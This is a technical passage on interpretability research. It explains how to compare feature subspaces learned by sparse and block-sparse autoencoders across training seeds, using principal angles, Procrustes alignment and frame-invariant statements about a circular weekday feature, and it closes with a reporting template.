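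The score also has to be compared with chance, which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give as $\max(p,q)/d$ for random subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$ in $d$ dimensions. For two planes in GPT-2 small this is 2/768, or 0.003, but it can be high for large subspaces. Delisle and Tan compared groups of autoencoder features from different seeds and found an overlap of 0.68 for a 455-dimensional group in GPT-2, where the chance level is 0.59. A 114-dimensional group in Pythia-6.9B had an overlap of only 0.27, but this is better evidence of a shared subspace because the chance level is 0.03.

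If the subspaces agree, orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation between the frames. The analyst runs both featurizers on the same inputs, subtracts the mean from each set of coefficient vectors, and writes the vectors as the rows of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) gives the solution, which uses a singular value decomposition:

$$Z_1^\top Z_2 = U\Sigma W^\top, \qquad R = UW^\top, \qquad E = \frac{\lVert Z_1R - Z_2\rVert_F}{\lVert Z_2\rVert_F}$$

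$R$ is the rotation or reflection that brings $Z_1$ closest to $Z_2$, and $E$ measures the disagreement that remains. $E$ is 0 if both runs place every input at the same position after this alignment, and about 1.41 for unrelated coefficients of equal size. If the determinant of $R$ is −1, the two frames are mirror images, and angles on a circle increase in opposite directions. If a featurizer doesn't force its directions to be orthonormal, the analyst should first compute an orthonormal frame for each block and rewrite the block's contributions in that frame.

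The coordinates are comparable after this step, but their agreement is not evidence that the axes are meaningful. On a perfect circle, two runs with arbitrary axes will match in every coordinate because the alignment has removed the difference. To test whether a criterion such as varimax picks the same axes in both runs, the analyst has to convert the axes to directions in activation space and compare them without aligning them, as in the earlier check on separate samples.

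Two blocks can also span the same subspace but be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this for single features of two image encoders. Li removed a feature, separately removed its closest match from another seed, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

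Li also tried a test that takes less compute, which compares what the two features add to the activation at their own layer. It mispredicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. It should extend to blocks with no alignment needed, because a block's contribution $Vz$ is the same vector in every frame.

### Two frames 40 degrees apart

A second training run might find the same plane as in the earlier 30-degree example, but with its frame turned by 40 degrees.

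| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | (1, 0, 0) | (0.766, 0.386, 0.514) |
| Second axis | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (−0.643, 0.460, 0.613) |
| Coefficient vector | (2, 1) | (2.175, −0.520) |
| Contribution to the activation | (2, 0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0.6, 0.8) |

An analyst who matches the axes one by one gets a cosine of 0.77 for each pair and might conclude that the runs only roughly agree. But the matrix of all four dot products is

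$$V_1^\top V_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.766 & -0.643 \\ 0.643 & 0.766 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a rotation, so both singular values are 1, both principal angles are zero, and the planes coincide. Procrustes analysis on shared inputs would recover the 40-degree rotation and leave no residual.

### Features that vanish and subspaces that stay

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in ordinary sparse autoencoders. They trained 96 of them on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, of which at most 64 could be active at once. Only the initial weights differed between runs.

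For each direction in one run, they computed a reappearance rate, the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5% (four runs or fewer). About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable.

The unstable features were concentrated in part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which equals $k$ for $k$ perpendicular directions of equal strength and is lower if some directions dominate. The effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 of the 768 dimensions for unstable features (roughly 450 to 500 dimensions) and 0.80 to 0.81 for equally large sets of stable features (about 620). The leading directions of one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features almost as well as the other run's own leading directions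 did. They conclude that seed dependence often reflects different choices of basis within a shared region.

That is good evidence for a shared region, but the region is much larger than a weekday block. It takes up more than half of the space, and a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the variance on average. Two random directions in 450 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.05, so a change of basis within the region would easily make individual features fail to reappear. In a plane, two matched frames differ by at most 45 degrees, so the cosine is at least 0.707. A reappearance test with a threshold of 0.7 can therefore miss the rotation of a two-dimensional block altogether.

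Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The subspaces that different runs learned for these 20 features still overlapped more than expected by chance.

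The example shows that features crowded into a small subspace can be unstable, but not that the data leave their directions undetermined. Twenty fixed vectors are not an isotropic distribution, and Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by clustering what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Rotation within the plane also can't easily explain the 25%. If a run had learned just four directions spaced 90 degrees apart in that plane, every direction another run learned there would lie within 45 degrees of one of them and count as a match. The learned directions must have bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane.

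### Other reasons for unstable features

The unstable features had little effect on the network. Gerasimov and colleagues set random samples of stable and unstable features to zero, using four times as many unstable ones because those are less active. Removing the unstable features still changed the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Many of the unstable features respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with "Tor".

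With features this weak, the training objective differs little between directions, so the initial weights could decide the outcome even if the data favour a particular basis. In an isotropic block, the objective is exactly equal for all directions, however strong the feature is. The interventions showed that the weekday plane strongly affects the answers to weekday questions, so weakness is unlikely to explain arbitrary axes there. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

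Feature stability depended strongly on the sparsity rule. Autoencoders that keep the 64 largest coefficients had 9.8% unstable features, compared with 0.3% for those trained with a penalty on absolute values, which had about the same sparsity but poorer reconstruction. This is consistent with basis ambiguity, because the absolute-value penalty depends on the choice of basis and can break ties. Agreement between seeds may therefore come from the objective's preference for certain directions rather than from how the network uses them.

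Bhalla and colleagues point out that different runs can also cover the same curved feature with different sets of partly overlapping directions. If one autoencoder covers a weekday ring with six directions and another uses eight, both recover the plane that contains the ring, but no rotation turns one set into the other.

Delisle and Tan found yet another cause. In the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous values put most of the variance along a single direction $v$, and in GPT-2 the share is 97%. The direction itself is well determined, but an autoencoder that only limits the number of active features can build it in many ways. For any unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $v$, the two unit vectors

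$$0.5\,v + 0.87\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

add up to $v$, and each run can settle on a different $u$. The pair needs coefficients that total 2, while a single feature along $v$ needs only 1. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the total, the share of GPT-2's 50 most important features that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%, with less than a 1% change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

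Without the penalty, the most important features in GPT-2 were the least reproducible, which seems to contradict the finding that unstable features matter little. However, a dictionary of 3,072 features typically had only about 65 of these, so random samples like those of Gerasimov and colleagues would contain few of them. Their importance is also partly an artefact, because removing one member of a pair leaves the other's $u$ component uncancelled. Massive activations don't explain most of the instability. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, 44% to 68% of all features reappeared, about as many as when they kept it.

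An analyst comparing two blocks should still check whether both contain this dominant direction. If two planes share it, their overlap is at least 0.5 even if they have nothing else in common.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends using stability across seeds to choose which features to interpret. Stability has a clear advantage over automatic descriptions because the share of stable features collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights, while the descriptions could still score well. For multidimensional features, the filter should test the whole block rather than its individual directions. Otherwise, it may discard a real circle because its axes are arbitrary.

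### Blocks that split

All of this assumes that each run has found the whole block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested that assumption by training ten block-sparse featurizers, differing only in their seed, on synthetic data where they knew every feature. The data had 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half line segments and half curved shapes, and each data point was the sum of four features. Each featurizer had 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four active.

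Jerpelea and Ananthram matched each feature to the block whose activity correlated with it most, which requires no choice of frame. Blocks mostly recurred between seeds. Segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always had a single block that recovered them well. The other shapes, which appear to include circles, had such a block in only some runs.

Depending on the run, explaining 80% of a feature's variance took one block, two blocks or more than eight, which counted as a failure. Every feature fit in a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so every shape could be recovered. The same thing happened when some features were made more likely to occur together.

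Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the same feature at about the same time, and their subspaces grew more alike for a while. The subspaces then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular, each covering variation that the other missed. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand why. A selection rule that stops strongly overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%.

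Procrustes analysis cannot repair a feature that is split across blocks. Suppose a circle lies in a single block in one run, but in another run its horizontal direction is in one block and its vertical direction is in a second. The principal angles between the first run's plane and either of these blocks are 0 and 90 degrees. Rotating the basis within each block doesn't help, because each block lacks one of the two directions. The analyst can detect the split by comparing the plane with the combined span of both blocks, since both angles are then zero. Combining blocks raises the overlap expected by chance, but for two three-dimensional blocks in 128 dimensions it is still only 6/128, or about 0.05.

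Splitting occurs in real models as well as in synthetic data. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained featurizers on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and found that most of the features they examined were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a feature.

### Statements that survive a change of frame

Once two runs agree on the plane of a circular feature, an analyst can test each statement about the feature by rotating or reflecting the axes in that plane. The table shows this test for an ideal weekday ring of radius one, centred on zero.

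| Statement | After a turn | After a reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Every day is at distance 1 from the centre | True | True |
| Tuesday's neighbours are Monday and Wednesday | True | True |
| Monday and Wednesday are 103° apart | True | True |
| The week goes around the circle once | True | True |
| Adding 51.4° moves Monday to Tuesday | True | False: it moves Monday to Sunday |
| The days run anticlockwise | True | False |
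| Monday is at 0° | False | Usually false |
| Coordinate 1 is highest at the weekend | Usually false | Usually false |

The first four statements need no convention. Steering by a relative angle nearly belongs with them. Let $R_\alpha$ be the matrix that turns a point by $\alpha$. Steering replaces the contribution $Vz$ with $VR_\alpha z$. In another frame $VQ^\top$, where the coefficients are $Qz$, the same instruction gives

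$$(VQ^\top)\,R_\alpha\,(Qz) = V\,(Q^\top R_\alpha Q)\,z$$

Rotations in a plane commute, so if $Q$ is a rotation, $Q^\top R_\alpha Q = R_\alpha$. If $Q$ is a reflection, $Q^\top R_\alpha Q = R_{-\alpha}$ and the point moves the other way. The instruction "turn by 51.4 degrees in the direction from Monday to Tuesday" describes the same rotation in every frame.

The remaining statements need a convention, such as the earlier rule that puts Monday at zero with angles increasing towards Tuesday. A principal component frame is also a convention. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* states that no basis is privileged, then uses a principal component frame to display its blocks.

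Some named directions are supported by evidence about the network and are not just conventions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, neurons write along the line that separates odd from even sums.

Radii and angles are comparable only between analysts who scale the block in the same way, because whitening can change both. Any invertible linear map that keeps the centre fixed preserves the order of the days and the number of turns, though it may reverse the direction.

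### A reporting template

A report on a circular block should include the block's location, how well its subspace recurs across training runs, which properties hold in every frame, which conventions the analyst chose, and how the network uses the block. The entries below apply this to the weekday plane that Gupta and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1 8B, whose activation space has 4,096 dimensions.

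| Item | Entry for the weekday plane |
|---|---|
| Location | Layer 28, at the token that names the day, in ordinary web text |
| Method | Plane fitted with day labels on about a third of 49,678 excerpts |
| Recurrence of the subspace | Requires a second fit on separate excerpts. List both principal angles and the chance overlap of 2/4,096, or 0.0005 |
| Shape | Seven clusters around a ring. Scatter of 0.65 radii, or 0.23 after subtracting the shift that context gives all seven days |
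| True in every frame | Days in calendar order, once around. Neighbours 0.90 radii apart |
| Undetermined without labels | Up to 14 rotations and reflections, if the spacing is even |
| Conventions | Ring's centre as the origin, Monday at 0°, angles increasing towards Tuesday, no whitening |
| Effect on the network | Steering around the ring at layer 2 changes the output in steps, with little change near each day |
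| Claims without support | A preferred pair of axes, a starting day within the plane, a separate "weekend" component |

If the plane came from a block-sparse featurizer, the third row would be the first to change. The analyst would then compare several seeds, report how many recovered the plane in one block, and check the rest for split blocks. If the overlap in that row were low, the later rows would apply to only one training run.

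Analysts can still use the word "weekend" under the last row. With the stated convention and an evenly spaced ring, Saturday would be at about 257 degrees and Sunday at about 309, so an analyst can define a weekend direction midway between them, at 283 degrees, and steer towards it. Another analyst with the same labels would find the same direction in activation space.
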